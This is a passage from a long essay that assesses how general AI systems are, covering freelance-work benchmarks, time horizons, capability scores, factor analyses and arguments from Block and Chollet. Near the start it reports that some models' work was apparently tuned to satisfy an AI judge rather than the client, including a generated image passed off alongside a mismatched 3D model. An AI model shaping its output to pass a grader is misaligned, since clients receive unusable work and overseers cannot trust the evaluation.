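People had therefore rejected at least 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge accepted. One client wanted a photorealistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, which a designer would make from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, and the Center for AI Safety thinks today's models are too clumsy with professional software to do so reliably. Another possible reason for the inflated scores is that the newer models had already revised their work until an AI critic approved it, so the work may have been better suited to satisfying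 an AI judge than a client.

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so models can often tell better work from worse. They have more trouble telling whether work is good enough. Both detailed cases and a comparison with human judges across a whole benchmark show this weakness, so the evidence for it is strong.

### Long unsupervised work

METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR calculates it by timing people on a set of software tasks and having models attempt the same ones. When GPT-5 was released in August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that its 50 percent horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes, which means that tasks had to be less than a fifth as long for GPT-5 to succeed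 four times in five.

In METR's original data, these horizons doubled about every four months. At that rate, GPT-5's horizons would have reached roughly 30 hours at 50 percent and five and a half hours at 80 percent by November 2026. These are projections, and horizons this long are becoming difficult to measure. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that it is becoming harder to tell how good they are. METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

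Human completion time is also an uneven measure of task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks can therefore do most 30-minute tasks, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in the model's success rate would change its horizon greatly.

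Outside software, tasks that take people longer aren't necessarily harder for models. The Center for AI Safety grouped its freelance projects by how long they had taken professionals, who needed a median of 11.5 hours, and found that models succeeded at least as often on the long projects as on the short ones. Models can do some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but they still could not do some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a video game in real time.

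So task length alone can't explain why models struggle to work unsupervised. A better test is whether a model can handle responsibilities that change during the day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a benchmark in which 18 models worked simulated nine-hour days, following an organization's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the models completed fewer than 20 percent. If each day's result were independent, Fable would complete all five days of a workweek about one week in six.

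Few employers would keep a person with that record, but performance varied widely between models. Someone who had tried only one of the bottom 13 models would conclude that AI can't do this sort of work at all.

There is little evidence about tasks that take longer than a day. Mollick stopped his business experiment before launch because he worried that customers would pay for a poor service. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on didn't exist yet. He thought he could make a real attempt at the business if he put in a few hours a week, but nobody found out whether Fable could have run it alone.

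### Visual and spatial work

Most of the freelance examples that the Center for AI Safety published are visual, and Fable 5's attempts at them were better than earlier models' but not good enough. When a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone, Fable's version was by far the best of the AI attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Its floor plans were more accurate than the other models', and its animation was smoother and better synchronized with the voiceover. A client still would not have accepted any of the three as finished.

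Those results date from July, and this weakness may be fading faster than the others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable also outperformed most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots.

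Using a computer through its screen is also partly a visual skill. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 percent and taken about 75 minutes.

Models were therefore below professional standard at much visual work in mid-2026. It is less clear whether this was still true at the end of the year. Fable 5.2 passes far more freelance projects than Fable 5 did, but we can't tell from the total how many of the additional projects were visual.

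### Learning on the job

A new employee who makes cluttered charts in the first week will usually have stopped by the third month. A model with fixed weights can improve in this way only through notes its harness keeps. This is a good reason to expect models to be weak at learning on the job, but it doesn't measure whether they are.

The studies above provide little direct evidence that models are poor at learning on the job, and of the five weaknesses, this one has the least support from tests of actual work. Hong and colleagues found that models were poor at picking up patterns from examples, which is a form of such learning, and the cluttered chart is an example of this weakness. However, each model had only one attempt at each of Epoch's tasks, the freelance projects had a limit of 24 hours, and the simulated workdays lasted nine hours. To find out whether a system improves with experience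 as a person does, researchers would have to keep it in the same job for weeks and give it the feedback that a colleague would get.

### Harnesses, vague briefs and the pace of improvement

Some of these failures may be due to the harness rather than the model, since adding a critic improved the freelance results. The Center for AI Safety also gave its July models a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a GPU for projects that needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent therefore reflects better harnesses as well as better models, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

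By the same reasoning, an even better harness might remove some of the remaining failures. For instance, it could check for blank results before a model writes up an experiment. But programmers can only write checks for mistakes they anticipate, and the models' worst mistakes in open-ended work are hard to anticipate. Adding another model as a critic is more flexible, but models pass work that clients would reject.

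Mollick couldn't tell whether the problem with the Auden course was the model's poor taste or his own failure to specify what he wanted. The brief was surely part of the problem, because "fun" means different things to different people. An unclear brief is a weaker explanation for the chart, because Epoch supplied many examples of the style it wanted and its designer managed the same task. The designer already knew the style from working there, so a newly hired designer might be a fairer comparison, but even a new hire could have asked a question or shown someone a draft. Epoch's standard is sensible for deciding whether to hand over a task, but some competent people would probably also fail to meet it with one attempt and no help.

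A model that fails because its brief was vague still has a shortcoming. Much of an employee's value comes from working out what a vague request means, and a system that needs every requirement in writing leaves that work to somebody else.

Models with poor judgment in open-ended research can still be very useful to researchers, who can supply the judgment themselves and let the models do the rest. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, could fully automate AI research, although it was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. In the same month, according to Newsroom America, METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

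The scores have also risen so fast that any list of weaknesses will soon be out of date. The best result on the Remote Labor Index has doubled about every three months. It can double only once more without exceeding 100 percent, so this trend is little help in predicting when models will manage the projects they still fail. When Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, first tried to hand his own tasks over to AI, it failed all of them. By October, Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, from its study because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch had begun to automate it. The 65 percent average therefore leaves out the task that models did best. If researchers keep removing tasks once models can do them, their tests will keep showing failures as long as there is anything models do badly.

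## What human-level generality means and how it is scored

Whether a system that still fails at some ordinary work has human-level generality depends on the definition, and AGI forecasters often use different ones. In December 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028. He meant AI agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. A month later Demis Hassabis, another co-founder and the company's chief executive, put genuine human-level AGI five to ten years away (Fortune, 2026). The two were forecasting different things, though they may also have disagreed about the pace of research.

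### Four definitions applied to one model

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The standard is one such person, rather than the combined knowledge of educated people. They exclude physical abilities and don't intend their measure to predict which jobs AI will automate.

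The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its co-founder François Chollet has turned this idea into a formal measure. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Mollick's standard is an AI that matches experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer.

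A well-educated adult meets the standards of Hendrycks and colleagues and of the ARC Prize Foundation almost by definition, but no individual meets OpenAI's or Mollick's. Even the best surgeon can't also outperform accountants, translators and plumbers at their own jobs. OpenAI's and Mollick's definitions describe something closer to a whole workforce, so a system could fall well short of them and still be as general as any person. It could also meet them while lacking something nearly every adult has, such as a memory of last week.

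OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice matters.

| Definition | Comparison group | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | No published score; its weights do not change with experience | Fails, unless notes kept by a harness count as memory |
| Efficient learning (ARC Prize) | A human learner | 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles | Passes this test, though the definition covers far more than puzzles |
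| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | People who do the work | Passed 20.8 percent of freelance projects | Fails |
| Intellectual work on a computer (Mollick) | Experts | Solved 49 of 50 physics calculations; Epoch would have accepted none of its 11 office tasks | Disputable |

The ARC-AGI-3 score comes from OpenAI. Mollick's definition gives no clear answer because it depends on which tasks make up "most". Astra matches experts where somebody has specified the problem exactly, but falls short where it has to work out what would be useful. People will probably say it meets the definition if they count mathematics, physics and programming problems, but not if they count what office workers do all day.

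OpenAI suggested in September that Astra had brought about AGI or come close, but the economic definition in OpenAI's own charter is one of the standards that Astra most clearly misses. That definition is also awkward because once software can do a task for pennies, people stop paying much for it, and the task becomes a smaller part of the economy. A system could therefore take over one kind of work after another while its share of "economically valuable work" hardly rose.

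### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued on a podcast in late 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized. People are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible sequences of moves. Meanwhile, robots still can't do what any cat can. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he added that we can't imagine every problem. On this view, we seem general to ourselves because we never notice the problems that are beyond us.

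A counting argument supports the claim that human abilities cover only a very small part of what is possible. A 10-by-10 grid of black and white squares can form 2^100 pictures, so there are 2^(2^100) ways to sort the pictures into two groups. Suppose a brain has 100 trillion connections and each stores 32 bits, which is generous. The brain then has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible states, enough to perform only a tiny fraction of these sorting tasks.

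But almost all of those tasks are worthless, because they amount to tossing a coin for every picture and memorizing the results. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in what it is learning. He considers a system general if its architecture could, in principle, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

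This exchange draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, answered arguments that rely on the theorem in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), written with Micah Goldblum and two colleagues. The paper points out that real problems are nothing like a random sample of possible ones. Real data have patterns that short rules can describe, and neural networks favor short rules. One kind of learner can therefore do well in fields that seem unrelated. For instance, the paper shows that networks designed for images can compress data unrelated to images.

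I think Wilson's reply is more useful for measurement than Hassabis's criterion. The criterion concerns what an architecture could learn with unlimited resources, so we can't use it to rank a child, an adult and a language model.

Wilson's argument at least says which problems matter, namely those with the kinds of pattern that the world contains.

LeCun objects to the word "general" but largely accepts "human-level", a phrase he uses himself. He told an audience at Davos that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, and he believes that machines can eventually reach it by other means. A claim of human-level generality needs to cover only the tasks that people do or could learn, at a stated level, not all possible problems. This ties the standard to humans' particular mix of strengths. Morris and colleagues accept that jaggedness has the same dependence, calling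 it an inherently anthropocentric concept, because a model looks uneven only in comparison with humans.

### The ten-ability score

Hendrycks and colleagues turn their definition into a score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 means AGI. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points.

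| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, working out unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
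| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into narrower parts, such as the five subjects in general knowledge, which are worth 2 points each. The tests are a specification rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand with the best material available at the time. This makes the score harder to train for than an ordinary benchmark, but two assessors could reach different totals.

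The equal weights are a choice, and they affect how much progress the score shows. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 10 of those points came from seeing and hearing. Someone who cared only about office work done in text would see a smaller improvement.

The most striking result is GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. The tests include recalling the gist of a story after a delay and applying a user's earlier correction without a reminder. Because its weights are fixed, GPT-5 by itself retains nothing from its conversations. A harness can keep notes for it, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, and they are wary of tasks that a system can solve by compensating for a missing one.

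People use notebooks too, and an employer doesn't care where a memory is stored, so it is reasonable to count a system's notes as memory for a fact like "the client hates pie charts". This argument is less convincing for a designer's feel for a house style, which takes several months to develop and which nobody has written down. A fair test would probably score the whole system, notes included, on both kinds of learning.

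The totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are out of date, but nobody seems to have published official scores for newer models. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only those two. Other tests provide hints about single abilities. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, tested factual recall and measured hallucination rates, meaning how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it didn't get right. The rate was 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Retrieval has improved but is still far from reliable. A newer model that still scores zero for storage can't total more than 90.

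### Averages and weak abilities

An average can hide the complete lack of an ability. A system that forgot every conversation could still score 90, which would sound like near-human generality. Similarly, a system that is mediocre at everything, scoring 60 percent on all ten abilities, has the same average as one that scores 100 percent on six and zero on the other four.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a measure that separates them. It uses the power mean of the ability scores s₁ to s_n, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

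M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n]^(1/p).

The exponent p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, M_p is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, so one very low score greatly lowers the result. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, rather than choosing one, and calls the result a coherence-adjusted score.

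| Measure (percent) | Ten scores of 60 | Six of 100, four of 0 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 60 | 60 | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 60 | 36 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence-adjusted score | 60 | 16 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati's average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total of 57, which makes little difference. The treatment of zeros matters more. If any ability scores zero, the power mean is zero whenever p is zero or less, so Fourati replaces each zero with one in a million. The choice of replacement greatly affects the stricter measures, although Fourati describes it as too small to affect the scores. With the published ability scores, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15 percent. Replacing its zero for memory with one in a thousand, which is still too little memory to be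 useful, raises the geometric mean to about 31 percent and the coherence-adjusted score from about 23 to 28 percent. GPT-5's adjusted score is far below its average either way, but the exact figure of 24 depends on an arbitrary number.

Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent. GPT-5's 24 percent on the measure is closer to those scores than its ordinary average is. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have made the match worse.

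The better argument for penalizing weak abilities is that some work requires all of them. Fourati considers a hypothetical model that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 percent on memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 54 percent, compared with about 15 percent for GPT-5. If GPT-5 can't do a job because it lacks memory, the geometric mean better reflects the value of that improvement.

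But only some weaknesses are bottlenecks. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a weakness that other abilities can offset and one that they can't. Someone who tends to forget future commitments can make up for it with careful planning, but excellent spatial reasoning won't help a driver who can't remember how to operate the car. A deaf adult might score zero on auditory processing, and a strict power mean would then absurdly put that person's general intelligence at or near zero. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, is a harder case. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. His intelligence was normal in one sense, yet he couldn't have done most jobs, and the same may be true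 of a model with fixed weights.

### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues measure unevenness separately from overall ability. They first convert each of a model's results to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average. They suggest capping these at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

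J = √[((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N],

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the mean of the z-scores. A model that is equally good or equally bad at everything has an index of zero.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had z-scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning. Their mean is about 0.49, and each score is about 1.50 away from it, so the index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, with a mean of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks and less uneven, because it improved more in visual reasoning, where its predecessor was weak.

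These numbers, which Morris and colleagues present only to illustrate the method, show very little about Gemini. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z-scores, so replacing either test could reverse the trend.

The tests' upper limits are another problem. A perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.50 in the mathematics contest and 1.57 on the visual puzzles. Any model that got everything right on both would have an index of 0.47, however uneven it was on harder problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 in mathematics, so it could hardly have scored higher. Some of the apparent smoothing may come from tests that had become too easy, and the cap on z-scores would hide superhuman skill in the same way.

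An index also needs a human figure for comparison, because individual people are uneven too. Morris and colleagues use the average of many people as their baseline, which has an index of zero by definition, but no individual is that even. If people's scores on two tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, an individual's index on those tests averages about 0.4. Giving a much longer list of tasks to the same people and models would show how much more uneven models are than a typical person.

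### Whether benchmark scores share a common factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" differently, to mean a single factor, g, that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers measure it by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this sum typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human data.

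In language models the figure is usually higher. Krakauer found that one component explained 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Ilić and Gignac had earlier found 66 percent among 591 models. So a model that does well on one benchmark is very likely to do well on the others.

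Some of the correlation between scores arises because samples include both old and new models, and the newer ones are better at nearly everything, as Epoch AI points out. Similarly, height would appear to predict vocabulary if researchers tested toddlers together with adults. When Krakauer removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict, the common component fell from 90 to 77 percent. Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in a large set of scores appeared to mostly reflect model size.

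Not every analysis finds just one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three that Burnell and colleagues reported in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracts eight. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the number of factors found depends partly on the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* uses varimax rotation, which spreads the variation so that each factor depends heavily on a few tests. This tends to break up a common factor even when there is one.

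Krakauer argues that the common factor is weakening as developers build specialized reasoning models. Among models released from September 2024 on, the factor explained 64 percent of the variation, compared with 92 percent for models from 2023 and early 2024. But the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm anything.

Krakauer also subtracted the common component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This mostly follows from the subtraction itself, so it is little evidence of trade-offs between skills. When five tests contribute about equally to a common component, each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to be about −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively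 correlated after the subtraction, as were school arithmetic and short programming tasks.

Even a very strong common factor would not show that models have human-level generality. Factor analysis uses differences between models, so it can't detect a weakness that they all share. If every model scored zero on long-term memory storage, that test would add no variation, and the analysis would give the same result without it.

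Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, and found weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks had missed. In one test, the test-taker searches for tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 across versions of this test when they had to rely on memory, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had this record, but several still scored near zero on the hard version that used images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy one, with large differences between identical runs.

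Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score in one condition from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text only repeated information already in the picture. On text versions of the three tests, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. The weakness was therefore mainly in handling images, which is consistent with the visual failures on freelance projects. The tests covered models from 2025 and a small group of people, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models now.

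### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmark scores have so much in common, Epoch AI combines them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It draws on 41 benchmarks. No model has taken all of them, so Epoch uses models that took several to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic equation as

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

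where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

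The index is good for ranking models and spotting changes in pace, but it does not show how close models are to people. Epoch estimates a task's difficulty from how other models do on it, so a task that any child could manage would count as very hard if models failed it. The intervals between scores also depend on the statistical model, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains by comparing the index to IQ. Going from 115 to 130 in IQ isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, and 10 points on the index may not represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale.

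Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software. It keeps the difficulty estimates from the main index but re-estimates each model's capability using only its results in one field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. These subscores can't show whether mathematics is advancing faster than software, because Epoch scales both to rise at the same overall rate as the main index. Only differences between models from about the same time mean much.

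Those differences exist but are often small. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Anthropic's models had consistently done better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their overall scores would suggest. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the gap in mathematics was within one point. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, had found a similar pattern across many benchmarks. It identified one large common component and a much smaller second one, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on the second component were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and mathematics.

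### Similar profiles in six systems

The common factor and the jagged profiles are compatible if models share the same strengths and weaknesses and differ mainly in overall level. Prunty and colleagues found roughly this in August 2026. They had two language models rate how much more than 19,000 test questions each required of various abilities, and then sorted those abilities into eight groups. They used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate how demanding a question it could handle in each group.

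They profiled three Gemini models and three of OpenAI's smaller models. All six had similar profiles, strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use objects to reach a goal, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. Scores varied much more between abilities than between systems. A single number can therefore rank such systems well without showing the weaknesses they all share.

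The pattern of strengths and weaknesses isn't completely fixed. All six systems had similar levels of knowledge, but the strongest stood out in planning and in integrating information. In planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on a logarithmic scale, and the next-best system scored 2.37. These differences suggest that better models may be improving in some of the weak areas, although reasoning about objects was still among the weakest abilities of even the best.

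The profiles probably exaggerate somewhat how far the weakest abilities fall below the others. Average accuracy on the questions that involved each ability ranged only from 46 to 65 percent, and the estimates for the three weakest abilities were the hardest to separate from the others. The sample was also small, with six systems from two companies, and did not include Claude or OpenAI's largest models. Most importantly, Prunty and colleagues did not give the questions to people. They defined difficulty levels separately for each ability, so a low planning score shows that a system failed relatively easy planning questions, but not whether a typical adult would have done better.

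## Why broad knowledge is not general intelligence

On the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for reasoning about new problems on the spot. It would be hard to find a person with that profile. People who know a lot of science, history and law usually acquired that knowledge by being good at learning, so knowledge is fair evidence of intelligence in people. It is much weaker evidence in a language model, because training provides more knowledge than any person could acquire.

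A system's knowledge, its current skill, and how easily it learns new skills are different things, as they are in people. Someone can know the rules of bridge and the names of its champions but play badly. A strong player may have taken one year or forty to reach that level. Someone who has never played cards might learn the game faster than either of them.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished crystallized ability, the knowledge and practiced skill a person has built up, from fluid ability, the capacity to reason through problems where past learning offers little help. A vocabulary quiz mostly tests crystallized ability, and a puzzle made of unfamiliar shapes mostly tests fluid ability. The two go together in people partly because people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge. A model acquires its knowledge differently, through training, so a high score on a law exam doesn't imply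 the same fluid ability in a model as it would in a law student.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter asked whether a library would be intelligent if knowledge were enough. They answered that stored information hardly counts as knowledge unless something can use it effectively for a number of purposes. They also asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns quickly but can't yet do much. In their view, solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and solving it eventually may take only a lot of trial and error. They considered intelligence closer to learning as fast as the problem allows.

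### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine more capable than a library to show that a machine could pass the Turing test without any intelligence. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the list of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Suppose an enormous team picks out every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. A machine stores these conversations. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine narrows the search to conversations that begin with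 all three lines, and so on. The machine always has a sensible answer, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because even when it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand.

Block compared this to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He looks brilliant to anyone who doesn't notice the copying. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

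Another reply is that a memorizing machine would need too large a table to exist. The Harvard blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls memorization the best argument against tests like Turing's, and introduces a paper arguing that no memorizing machine could pass one. Block himself supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 conversations. Even a machine that stored only one reply to each thing the judge might say would need about 10^75 entries for five remarks and 10^90 for six, which is more than the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe.

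Block answered that his lookup-table machine only had to be logically possible, which is fair for an argument about what the word "intelligence" means, but does not make the machine a good picture of a language model. A model with a few hundred billion weights can store only a tiny fraction of such a table, so when it responds sensibly to a sentence that nobody has written before, it must be using something more general than a stored reply. The quality of its answers alone does not show how much more general.

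### Chollet's argument

François Chollet turned this worry into a proposal for measuring intelligence in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). His first premise is that developers can produce skill at any fixed task by building in knowledge, such as rules about good chess positions, or by training on enough data, such as millions of games. With enough of either, a system can become extremely good at the task and remain useless at everything else. Legg and Hutter had made the same observation about Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but programmers would have to modify Deep Blue.

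Skill alone does not show intelligence, because a high score may reflect the cleverness of the programmers or the size of the dataset. Chollet concluded that a measure of intelligence has to compare the skill a system gains with the knowledge and experience used to gain it, and that the test tasks have to differ from the ones the system practiced on.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Someone could accept that skill at one task proves little and respond by testing skill at a very large number of tasks.

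Chollet's formula, simplified to allow one fixed course of practice for each task, is

I = average over all tasks T of [w_T × G_T / (P_T + E_T)].

- I is the system's intelligence over a stated range of tasks, and T is any one task in that range.
- w_T is the value placed on reaching a set level of skill at the task.
- G_T is the generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of what the task requires that the practice did not supply.
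- P_T is prior knowledge, the useful information about the task that the system had at the start.
- E_T is experience, the useful information that it received during practice.

If the practice already contains everything the test requires, G_T is zero, and even a perfect score adds nothing to I.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game. System A wins 90 percent of its games after 20 practice rounds, and system B needs 20,000 rounds to reach the same win rate. Each round supplies one unit of useful information, and both systems start with 10 units. If w is 1 and G is 0.5, then A scores 0.5/(10 + 20), or about 0.017, and B scores 0.5/(10 + 20,000), or about 0.000025. A is about 670 times as efficient, although both would score the same on a test of final skill.

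Now suppose we learn that A's developers had trained it on several close variants of the game, so it began with 19,990 units instead of 10. Needing only 20 rounds of practice is no longer impressive, because A wasn't starting almost from scratch. Its denominator becomes 20,010, and its score is the same as B's.

Nobody can determine P for a real language model. Such a model is trained on trillions of tokens, an unknown portion of which concern card games. Chollet's full definition measures information by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no algorithm can calculate in general. The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that generalization can be measured at all.

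Chollet's practical answer was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few demonstrations of an unstated rule, and solving it is supposed to require only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting and the notion of an object. This keeps prior knowledge and experience roughly equal across test-takers, so nobody has to measure them, but it also greatly narrows the range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, warns that the test may therefore measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. This objection applies more to the test than to Chollet's definition, because his formula doesn't restrict the tasks in this way.

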